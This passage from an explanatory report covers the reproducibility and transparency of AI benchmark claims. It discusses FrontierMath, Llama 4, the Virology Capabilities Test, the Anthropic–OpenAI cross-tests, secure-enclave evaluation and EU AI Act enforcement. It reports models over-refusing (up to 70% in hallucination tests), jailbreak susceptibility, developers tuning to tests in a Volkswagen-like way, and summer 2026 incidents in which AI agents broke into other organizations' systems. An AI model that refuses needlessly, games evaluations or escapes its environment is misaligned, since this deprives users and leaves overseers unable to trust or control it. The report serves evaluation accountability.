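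Epoch AI responded to the dispute by finalizing a held-out set of about 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. If a model does much better on the other problems than on these, the developer has probably benefited from having the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* includes this comparison for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. By then the benchmark also had a Tier 4 of research-level problems, and for some of these Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the solutions.

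| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (237 and 53 problems) | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 (28 and 20 problems) | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions, so they give no sign that OpenAI gained from its access. But the held-out sets are small. In Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so this check could reliably detect only an unfair advantage of around 15 points or more.

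### FrontierMath in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the version released on June 12, for which the group corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. In both tests, some of o3's answers that were marked wrong may therefore have been right. Repeating a test with the same faulty answer key can't reveal such mistakes.

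OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised Tier 4 in September 2026, a score of 97.6%. These problems are much harder than most of those o3 faced, so comparing o3's 25.2% with Astra's 97.6% understates how much AI has improved.

The Astra announcement had some of the same problems as o3's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's Tier 4 score stayed the same, but the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. With 41 problems, those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, scaffold and run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of the performance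 available to users.

This is a reasonable aim, but the o3 announcement failed to meet it. OpenAI considered lowering a cybersecurity score for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11.5% back to 5.5%, because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't use. But readers needed an internet archive to find out what had changed. Two Stanford researchers complained that the system card did not even give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal test of hallucination (making things up).

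Epoch AI has since made a test with no answer key to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tests whether models can prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, using Lean, a program that checks proofs. Every model gets the same problems and the same $300 budget per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. A developer could still practice on these conjectures, since they are public, but a model that produced a valid proof would have solved a real problem in mathematics, however it found the proof.

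### Llama 4 and Reflection 70B

Meta's Llama 4 is a simpler example of a score that belonged to a different version. In April 2025, Meta ranked high in Chatbot Arena's user votes with an experimental version tuned for conversation, but the version people could download was different. Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its scores this way, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" its benchmark results.

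Outsiders who ran Reflection 70B, an open-weight model from September 2024, could not reproduce its announced scores. They discovered this within days because they could download the model as soon as they read the claims. They had to wait almost four months for o3, and the model they then got was different from the one OpenAI had tested.

### How many published scores could be repeated

These cases became famous because somebody tried to reproduce the score. Usually nobody tries, or at least nobody publishes the attempt. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only the developer or only independent evaluators.

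They built four signals to help readers judge a score. Reproducibility shows whether the record has the settings needed to run the test again. Completeness shows how much of the documentation about the benchmark and its results is available. Provenance shows who reported the score and any known risks of using the benchmark. Comparability shows whether scores from different set-ups or organizations differ by more than 5%.

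Only 3.5% of about 50,000 combinations of a model, benchmark and measure had every detail on a short reproducibility checklist. For ordinary tests, the checklist includes only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of its output. For tests of AI agents, it also includes the scaffold, a plan of the evaluation and its limits. Even a complete record might not be enough to repeat a test, since the checklist leaves out the random seed and the hardware.

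In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. This fits the transparency index, in which only two of 13 companies published the code and prompts for their capability tests.

Some of the missing details may exist in papers or code that the database didn't capture, so 3.5% is probably a little too pessimistic. The researchers also found that scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measure. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, which can easily cause differences that large on a small benchmark. But readers can't tell chance from a real difference in method without knowing the methods.

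### The minimum record

EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* has a checklist for companies about to announce a score. It includes the name and version of the testing software, runnable code, the model's settings, the exact questions and measure, and a dated source for every number. The cases above and Epoch AI's experience of running benchmarks suggest a slightly longer list:

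| What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and whether customers can use it | OpenAI tested a preview of o3 that it never sold |
| The benchmark version and which questions the model got | OpenAI ran o3 on only 477 of the 500 problems in a software engineering benchmark because of technical trouble, as Epoch AI notes |
| The full prompt and settings, including reasoning effort | Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an announced score of 65% on a science benchmark, but Epoch AI got 55% and couldn't trace the exact cause |
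| The code for the scaffold and tools | GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a more powerful one |
| The limits on tokens, time and attempts | GPT-5 Pro's score on Tier 4 was 13% with one attempt and 17% with two |
| The company hosting the model and the interface used | MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on one test between two interfaces to its model |
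| The grading method, including how missing answers count | On its high setting, o3 returned only 37 of 100 answers on ARC-AGI-1, and 82% of those were right |
| The number of runs and the standard error | On a benchmark with 198 questions, Epoch AI found that scores of 74% and 80% were not significantly different |
| Who paid for the benchmark and who has seen the answers | The mathematicians behind FrontierMath learned about OpenAI's access only after the o3 announcement |

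A developer can publish all of this without revealing any private questions. Epoch AI keeps almost all of FrontierMath secret but publishes its prompt, token limits, code, change log, and complete transcripts for ten sample problems. Outsiders can't rerun the private part, but they can see what Epoch AI did and try the same method on the sample. In December 2024, OpenAI could have explained its 25.2% score the same way in a page or two. Tests of hazardous knowledge need more precautions, since even a sample question could be dangerous.

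## Repeating risk tests that are too hazardous to publish

Publishing a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is risky because the questions and answers might themselves help someone make one. Outsiders can't repeat the test without them, so some of the most important results are also among the hardest to check. Epoch AI also keeps most of FrontierMath private, but its mathematics problems are harmless, and the purpose is to keep the scores meaningful.

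### Why testers keep questions private

The most obvious reason not to publish a risk test is misuse. ISED points out that a good test in this area may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons, and that a full account of successful jailbreaks would give attackers instructions. This concern is sensible, but ISED offers no data or examples of anyone misusing a published test. The danger also depends on what people can already find, so publishing an answer adds little if a free chatbot already gives it.

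Testers also worry about contamination, or train-test overlap, which ISED calls a well-established problem. Test makers take precautions against it. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept its fully private set off the company's servers, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

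A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing the questions, if it knows how the testers will score the answers. If they measure only the share of dangerous requests that a safety filter catches, the developer could raise a filter's score from 90% to 100% by making it block every request, including harmless ones. Bucknall and colleagues give the real example of Volkswagen, whose software recognized an official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. Outside the test, the software made the pollution controls less effective. The case comes from another industry, but it is good evidence that a company may exploit a test it knows in detail. AI developers would find this easier, because they usually know when outsiders are testing and they control the model throughout.

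Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, but these mostly apply to the model rather than the test. They want to hide a model's weights, design and training methods because competitors would benefit from them, and they may hide training data to protect themselves from copyright claims.

Readers can often tell why a test is withheld by asking who it is being kept from. Misuse is a reason to keep a test from the general public, while contamination and tuning are reasons to keep it from developers. If a developer won't show its own weapons test even to a government institute with good security, misuse is probably not the whole explanation.

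### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, has become a common way to measure whether models can help with difficult laboratory work. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the group made the test, with 68 virologists contributing more than 500 questions from their own experience. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists as 57, so the two figures may cover different groups.) Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

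Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with images. This filter makes VCT a better test of expertise but also makes its answers more valuable to someone with bad intentions, because they are hard to find elsewhere.

SecureBio limited the danger by leaving out a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous. The remaining methods are standard, and researchers use them every day for beneficial work, though some could also be used for harm. VCT therefore measures how well a model troubleshoots virology experiments, not how dangerous its answers are.

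Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio matched to their specialties. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the same questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

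The experts' average looks very low for questions in their own specialties, partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing and partly because the answer key is a consensus among several virologists, which individuals often missed. A model can therefore do well by knowing what most experts would say, which is useful but not quite the same as being right. SecureBio also found a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the key. Outsiders can't judge who was right without seeing the key, and the errors in FrontierMath show that faulty questions can remain in a private test for a long time.

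Scores have risen considerably since then. xAI reported 60% to 71% for Grok 4 in August 2025, and in 2026 SecureBio found that a pre-release model outscored every other model it had tested on VCT. The test may have changed too. In November 2026, Reflection AI reported that it had 279 questions and used only those without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%. SecureBio may have dropped faulty questions or held some back. Either way, the older and newer scores are not strictly comparable.

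SecureBio didn't explain in its 2025 announcement who could get the questions or on what terms. OpenAI evidently had them, because it ran its own version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio has since published general rules for its assessments. It shares some tests with collaborators and keeps others private, running them on developers' behalf. It doesn't give companies the solutions to the private tests. It reports only overall scores, so that companies can't work on particular questions, and it forbids them to train on any part of its tests. SecureBio says its future reports will disclose whether each test is private, shared or public.

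Like Epoch AI, SecureBio checks for cheating and leaks by comparing scores on held-out questions with scores on the rest, but SecureBio doesn't share its held-out questions with anyone outside the organization. It also adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find.

As with FrontierMath, a small held-out set can reveal only a large unfair advantage. Even if SecureBio held back half of VCT's original 322 questions, a leak would have to raise a score of about 44% by around 11 points to stand out clearly. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of questions for a different reason: developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training.

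### Sample questions and harmless substitutes

The simplest way to disclose part of a secret test is to publish a few of its questions. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks for at least one. But outsiders still have to trust the score, and the developer may have chosen an unusually impressive question. Where the real questions are too dangerous to publish, ISED suggests inventing some and explaining how the testers made and validated the real ones. This is safer but less informative, because outsiders can't tell how closely the invented questions resemble the real ones.

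Testers can also replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills, and publish that test in full so anyone with access to the model can repeat it. A low score is fairly reassuring, since a model that can't troubleshoot ordinary experiments probably can't troubleshoot dangerous ones either. A high score is harder to interpret, because the developer may have removed the most dangerous knowledge from the model and left the rest.

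Someone with access to both tests could measure how well results on the harmless one predict results on the dangerous one. They could publish that relationship without revealing any hazardous questions, which would give outsiders a much better idea of what a score on the harmless test means.

### Letting a second team repeat the work

A developer that can't publish a test may still be able to share it with a trusted team. For selective disclosure, ISED advises sharing hazardous datasets only with vetted people who need them for legitimate purposes, and sending jailbreak methods securely to the model's developer or to government institutes. The public would get a general description of the data and set-up.

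ISED also says that developers may need detailed findings to fix their models, while SecureBio gives them only overall scores. Both approaches can be right because they suit different tests. A developer needs the details of a jailbreak to block it, but doesn't need the answers to a knowledge test, and having them would make the model's next score less trustworthy.

Government institutes have practiced working together on harmless tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

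Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the network's first exercise. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download:

| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), before debugging | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
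| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first result on GSM8K implied that the model got about one problem in ten wrong, nearly three times the American error rate, even though both teams had given it the same eight worked examples. The institutes traced the differences to the software that picked out the model's final answer and to the limit on how much the model could write while reasoning.

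The 9.4-point gap on SQuAD2.0 came from deliberate choices. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving its instructions. The other two teams used basic instructions, with four worked examples from Singapore and none from the UK. There was no error to correct, so the institutes looked at how scores varied with the method. The test measures how well models avoid making up answers, so a safety conclusion could have depended on which country ran it.

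These discrepancies arose under about the easiest conditions possible, with public questions and a downloadable model. The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together to explain the GSM8K results. In a weapons test, the transcripts might contain dangerous answers, so a second team would need permission to see much more than the questions. Without that access, it could report a different score but might never find out why.

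A later exercise came closer to risk testing. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models on two public sets of hacking challenges. The institutes agreed on a common set-up, but each then varied different settings, so they were not simply repeating the same test.

Each model made ten attempts at every challenge. On the easier set, one model solved 57% of the challenges on only some of its attempts, and the other model 49%. A second team that tried each challenge only once could therefore get different results on individual challenges even with an identical set-up. The models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A team that repeats a hazardous test in the same faulty environment may underestimate the danger again.

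Even a published report can have errors that readers can catch. In their statistical analysis, Seah and colleagues found that Model E got worse as they increased the randomness of its answers, while Model F was unaffected. In their key findings, the two models are reversed.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.1. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The tests mainly measured how models behave, such as whether they deceive people or can be jailbroken, and not what they know about weapons.

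OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in hallucination tests. This avoided many false statements but made the models less useful, and when they did answer, their accuracy was still low. The Claude models also resisted jailbreaks less well overall than o3 and o4-mini. In one jailbreak test, however, they did as well as o3 after OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automated grader. A rival that published only the automated scores would have made the Claude models look less safe than they were.

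VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that ordinary chat models such as GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, so the cross-tests gave the public some of the missing information.

The comparisons were not entirely fair. Some of OpenAI's test conversations came from people who had been trying to defeat particular OpenAI models. OpenAI replayed these conversations to the Claude models, which may have had different weaknesses that nobody looked for. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned against sweeping conclusions.

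Neither company set out to repeat the other's tests, so the exchange couldn't confirm the scores in either company's system cards. It did let each company run private tests on a competitor's model without handing over the questions in advance. This protection was incomplete, because OpenAI sent its questions to Anthropic's models through a public API, whose operator could in principle record them.

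Such an exchange also depends on goodwill between competitors. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools the same month over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Bucknall and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "mutual privacy" problem. A conflict arises when the model's owner wants to withhold something the evaluator needs. For example, the evaluator may need to inspect the internal activity of a model whose design is secret. The problem is mutual when the evaluator also wants to withhold something the owner needs.

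The second conflict arises because the owner wants to know that the evaluator is following the agreed rules and protecting confidential information. The easiest way to find out is to watch what the evaluator does, which can reveal the test questions even though the owner doesn't need them. Some companies offer to retain no data from certain customers, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this.

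The least technical of the three solutions considered is a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the test and tells each side only what it needs to know. Outsiders would no longer have to take the developer's word for the score, but they would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control.

Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof proves that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use such methods to prove that an evaluator had tested the same model that customers use, without revealing the model's weights. But the auditing proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let the model's owner see the whole audit, so they protected the model but not the test. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving that a company wasn't recording an evaluator's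 questions.

The remaining option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that hides data and software from the rest of the machine. The developer would load the model, the evaluator would load the test, and only the score would come out. An early demonstration ran a benchmark this way, though the evaluator could still see the model's architecture. The method would suit the multiple-choice version of VCT much better than a human uplift trial or an open-ended search for jailbreaks.

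A working enclave would let outsiders check that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not whether the questions were good or whether the testers had brought out the model's full ability. Secrecy could even make elicitation worse, because developers often know best how to get good results from their own models. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped more if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access to the model and more information about it, even if the evaluators waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows. This seems right when tuning is the main worry, but less so when an evaluator has only a few days.

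Evaluators of open-weight models need none of this machinery.

### Checking the claim that a test is too dangerous to share

A developer can use danger as an excuse to withhold an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't read the withheld material to check whether the danger is real. They can still ask whether the danger applies to everything the developer withheld. ISED would withhold hazardous datasets and the details of successful attacks, but it expects evaluators to publish the purpose of a test, the model's settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest.

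When Anthropic reported its uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, for instance, it had a reasonable case for withholding the participants' plans, but it could have explained what its ± figures meant without helping anyone build a weapon.

It also helps to set the rules for redaction before seeing the results. SecureBio withholds material as too hazardous if it is in the refusal set of BioTIER, a test of which biology requests a model should refuse, or if outside experts and officials advise against publishing it. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but have no authority to hide poor results. SecureBio also says whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. The hazard rule still leaves SecureBio some discretion, because readers can't see what the outside experts advised.

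SecureBio's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluator can publish without revealing anything dangerous. SecureBio reported that the model refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk requests, while the best models refused over 90%. It also disclosed that OpenAI's biological filters were off during testing, so readers can take into account that the comparison may be unfair to the model.

Someone independent has to read the material that remains secret. The outside body that vouches for withheld details under STREAM could do this, but it should also say whether the material is really dangerous and whether it weakens the developer's conclusion. These are separate questions, because dangerous material can also weaken the conclusion.

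Independent readers will probably still approve too much secrecy, because they could face severe criticism for releasing something harmful, but hardly anyone would notice if they withheld something harmless. One remedy is to review old decisions as public knowledge changes. If models that anyone can download come to answer nearly all of VCT correctly, the risk of misuse will be a much weaker reason to keep its questions private. The risk of contamination will still be a good reason for as long as anyone wants to use the test.

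## What the European Union requires

A regulator can read a risk test that a developer can't safely publish. In the European Union, this is partly the job of the AI Office, the department of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models. Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a detailed report on their most powerful models. They only have to publish a summary, and sometimes they don't have to publish one at all.

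### A short law and a long voluntary code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to run and document adversarial tests. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces this provision. A systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

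Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run, what to report or whether to involve outsiders. The Commission appointed independent experts to work out such details and published their Code on July 10, 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Every company that accepts them must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

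Companies must comply with the Act, but they can choose whether to sign the Code. A company that signs can show that it complies by following the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this means less administrative work and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

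### What the AI Office receives

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The signatory can redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the signatory must explain without delay why it considers the risks acceptable.

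Google took 22 days to publish its first short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the Code had applied then, Google would have had to send the AI Office the full report by April 15, 2025, even with the maximum delay. That was the day before the card came out. Google's main defense was that the release was "experimental". The chapter has no exemption for such releases, though a company could still argue about what counts as putting a model on the market.

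The Model Report has to include a fairly full demonstration. Samwald and colleagues list the following, among other things:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks
- how the company ran and scored each test, what the tasks were, and how it elicited the model's abilities
- comparisons with human performance where they apply, and across versions of the model
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
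- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold

This would fill some of the worst gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the 2025 cards.

Random samples are better than examples a developer would choose for itself, but five serve mainly as a spot check. If a model misbehaved in 5% of its test runs, five random runs would include at least one bad one only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). With 100 runs, the chance would be over 99%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and developers must also hand over any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

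The requirements for reporting uncertainty are weaker. Statistical significance appears in the chapter only as one example of how a company might show that its results are sound. A company could apparently still report a ± figure without defining it, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, and explain it only if the AI Office asked.

Companies must update the report when something seriously undermines their justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Each update comes with a changelog, so the AI Office should be able to follow the kind of revisions that PauseAI had to reconstruct from the Internet Archive.

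### When companies must use outside evaluators

Signatories must test a model themselves and also have independent outsiders evaluate it. Evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need relevant expertise and good information security.

There are two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The reference can be a model that has already been through the Code's full assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code came out, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

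This makes sense for small models that don't add to the danger. But companies can disregard minor increases in capability if they judge that these don't materially increase the risk, so the "ratcheting" that McCaslin and colleagues warned about could still happen. Requiring newer reference models to go through the full assessment reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The other exception applies when a company searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a search. The company can then go ahead without one, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Several experienced evaluators already work for the largest developers, so those developers would have trouble using this exception unless they offered terms that no good evaluator would accept.

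Evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and computing power. Access can include the model's internal activity and versions with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly because "appropriate" is so vague. The chapter is a little clearer about time, giving at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most evaluations. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got much less time, although Anthropic had already signed the Code. That doesn't prove a breach, because 20 days is only an example and one of the exceptions might have applied.

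After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Signatories must not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately misusing private data. Signatories normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

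This covers both parts of the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, protection from lawsuits and from account suspensions. But it seems to protect only evaluators whom the company has accepted, using criteria that it writes and publishes. The company could still sue an artist who tests an image generator without asking, or suspend their account. The 30-day limit also doesn't clearly apply to testing before release, so a company could probably still demand to approve a report before publication, as OpenAI did with METR's report on GPT-5.

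### How this duty changed between drafts

The first draft, from November 2024, stated the duty more broadly and vaguely. The Decoder quoted it as requiring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, the experts proposed 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, including one specifically on outside assessors. The final version of the chapter has ten commitments, and most of the rules on outside evaluators are in an appendix.

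Moving the duty to an appendix matters little, since signatories have to follow the appendix too. It matters more that the AI Office is no longer a suggested tester. Under the final text, the Office receives the evaluators' reports, if confidentiality agreements allow, and an explanation of why the company chose those evaluators. It can still test models itself under the Act. But evaluators gained a definition of independence, a suggested minimum time and a promise against retaliation, which are much easier to enforce than "sufficient" testing.

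The experts also gave up on including key performance indicators, which might have made compliance easier to measure, and wrote stricter reporting commitments instead.

The final chapter doesn't record who asked for which change. Companies had good opportunities to ask for changes. On its page about the third draft, the European Commission promised dedicated workshops for model developers and national governments, and the experts planned to invite civil society groups and businesses that use the models to additional workshops. These plans are evidence of access, but they don't show that developers won the exceptions or that civil society groups won the protections for evaluators.

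### Whether anyone must be able to repeat a test

On paper, signatories must make sure their evaluations are reproducible, meaning that other researchers could get consistent results using the same data and code under the same conditions.

But Samwald and colleagues let companies show this in several ways. A company can have independent third parties reproduce the result, or give the AI Office enough of its data, code and documentation. It can also point to its use of public interfaces, technical standards and tools, but this is much weaker evidence because two teams can use the same public benchmark and still get different scores, as the American and Singaporean institutes did.

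Nobody has to repeat a test, and the company doesn't have to give the public the material needed to repeat one. Giving that material only to a regulator is a sensible compromise for hazardous biology tests. There is less reason to do this for ordinary tests, but the chapter doesn't require companies to treat the two differently.

### What reaches the public

Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must contain high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. Signatories can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a similarly safe model.

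| Rung | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The full reasoning behind the decision to release | A high-level summary, if necessary |
| Demonstration | Results, methods, human comparisons and random samples | No scores or examples required |
| Third-party evaluation | Available reports, the access given, and the reasons for choosing the evaluator | Whatever evaluators are free to publish |
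| External reproducibility | Data, code and documentation, if the company uses this way of showing it | Nothing required |

A company that wants to publish little could argue that informing the AI Office is enough to deal with the risk. A critic could reply that publication is nearly always necessary because outsiders often find mistakes in published tests. It is unclear which reading would be accepted. The chapter also sets no deadline for the summary.

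Summaries also don't need a standard title or format. Many signatories already publish system cards or model cards, which may serve as summaries, but the report itself is confidential, so readers can't check what the company left out of the card.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several others are small European developers, to whom the chapter on systemic risk may never apply.

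xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The company said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that month that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second claim has some support, since Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators. But the AI Office, in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, treats them as a key part of the Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If that interpretation holds, Meta will need outside evaluators or a convincing substitute for them.

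DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not on the list either. The Act still applies to any of their models that pose a systemic risk and are on the EU market.

No one has yet shown that signing the Code makes companies more open about their tests. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on the 2025 transparency index, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The index also covers models from before the Code existed, so the difference probably reflects which companies chose to sign.

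### Enforcement up to December 2026

Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that enforcement against model developers began on schedule, on August 2, 2026.

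The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36. A unit that size could check a few important tests thoroughly, but it probably couldn't rerun most of the tests developers send.

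The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations.

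The second question could be especially useful, because Casper and colleagues couldn't tell from public evidence how many problems companies had fixed quietly. The AI Office can require an answer and fine a company that keeps ignoring its requests, but the public will learn the answer only if the AI Office or the companies release it.

The first hard case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organizations' systems in the summer. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. The companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). One question is whether the companies' models run in environments they can't break out of.

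Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the AI Office has little power over a model during the period when Apollo Research thinks outside scrutiny is most needed. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act's scope because they never released it.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this some support. It treats a model as being on the market once the developer sells or puts into service a system that contains it. The exception for purely internal uses doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A model that a company's own staff use every day might therefore fall under the Act, while one that exists only in a test might not. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in the Code that they should assess risks during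 development too, but that commitment is voluntary and can't extend the law.

By early December, the publicly reported enforcement steps were requests for information, not fines or orders to withdraw a model. Civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The AI Office has also started to define what it expects from evaluators. In July it presented experts from 19 organizations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, announced a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside companies. The questions include what access these evaluators should have, whether a regulator should grade them, and when a company may redact or delay their findings.

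The workshop won't change the law, but the answers could still matter. Signatories have promised evaluations that are at least "state of the art", a standard that rises as methods improve. If the AI Office concludes that some risks now call for evaluators inside the company, it could expect this of signatories without a change to the Code.

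## What American law requires and what was dropped

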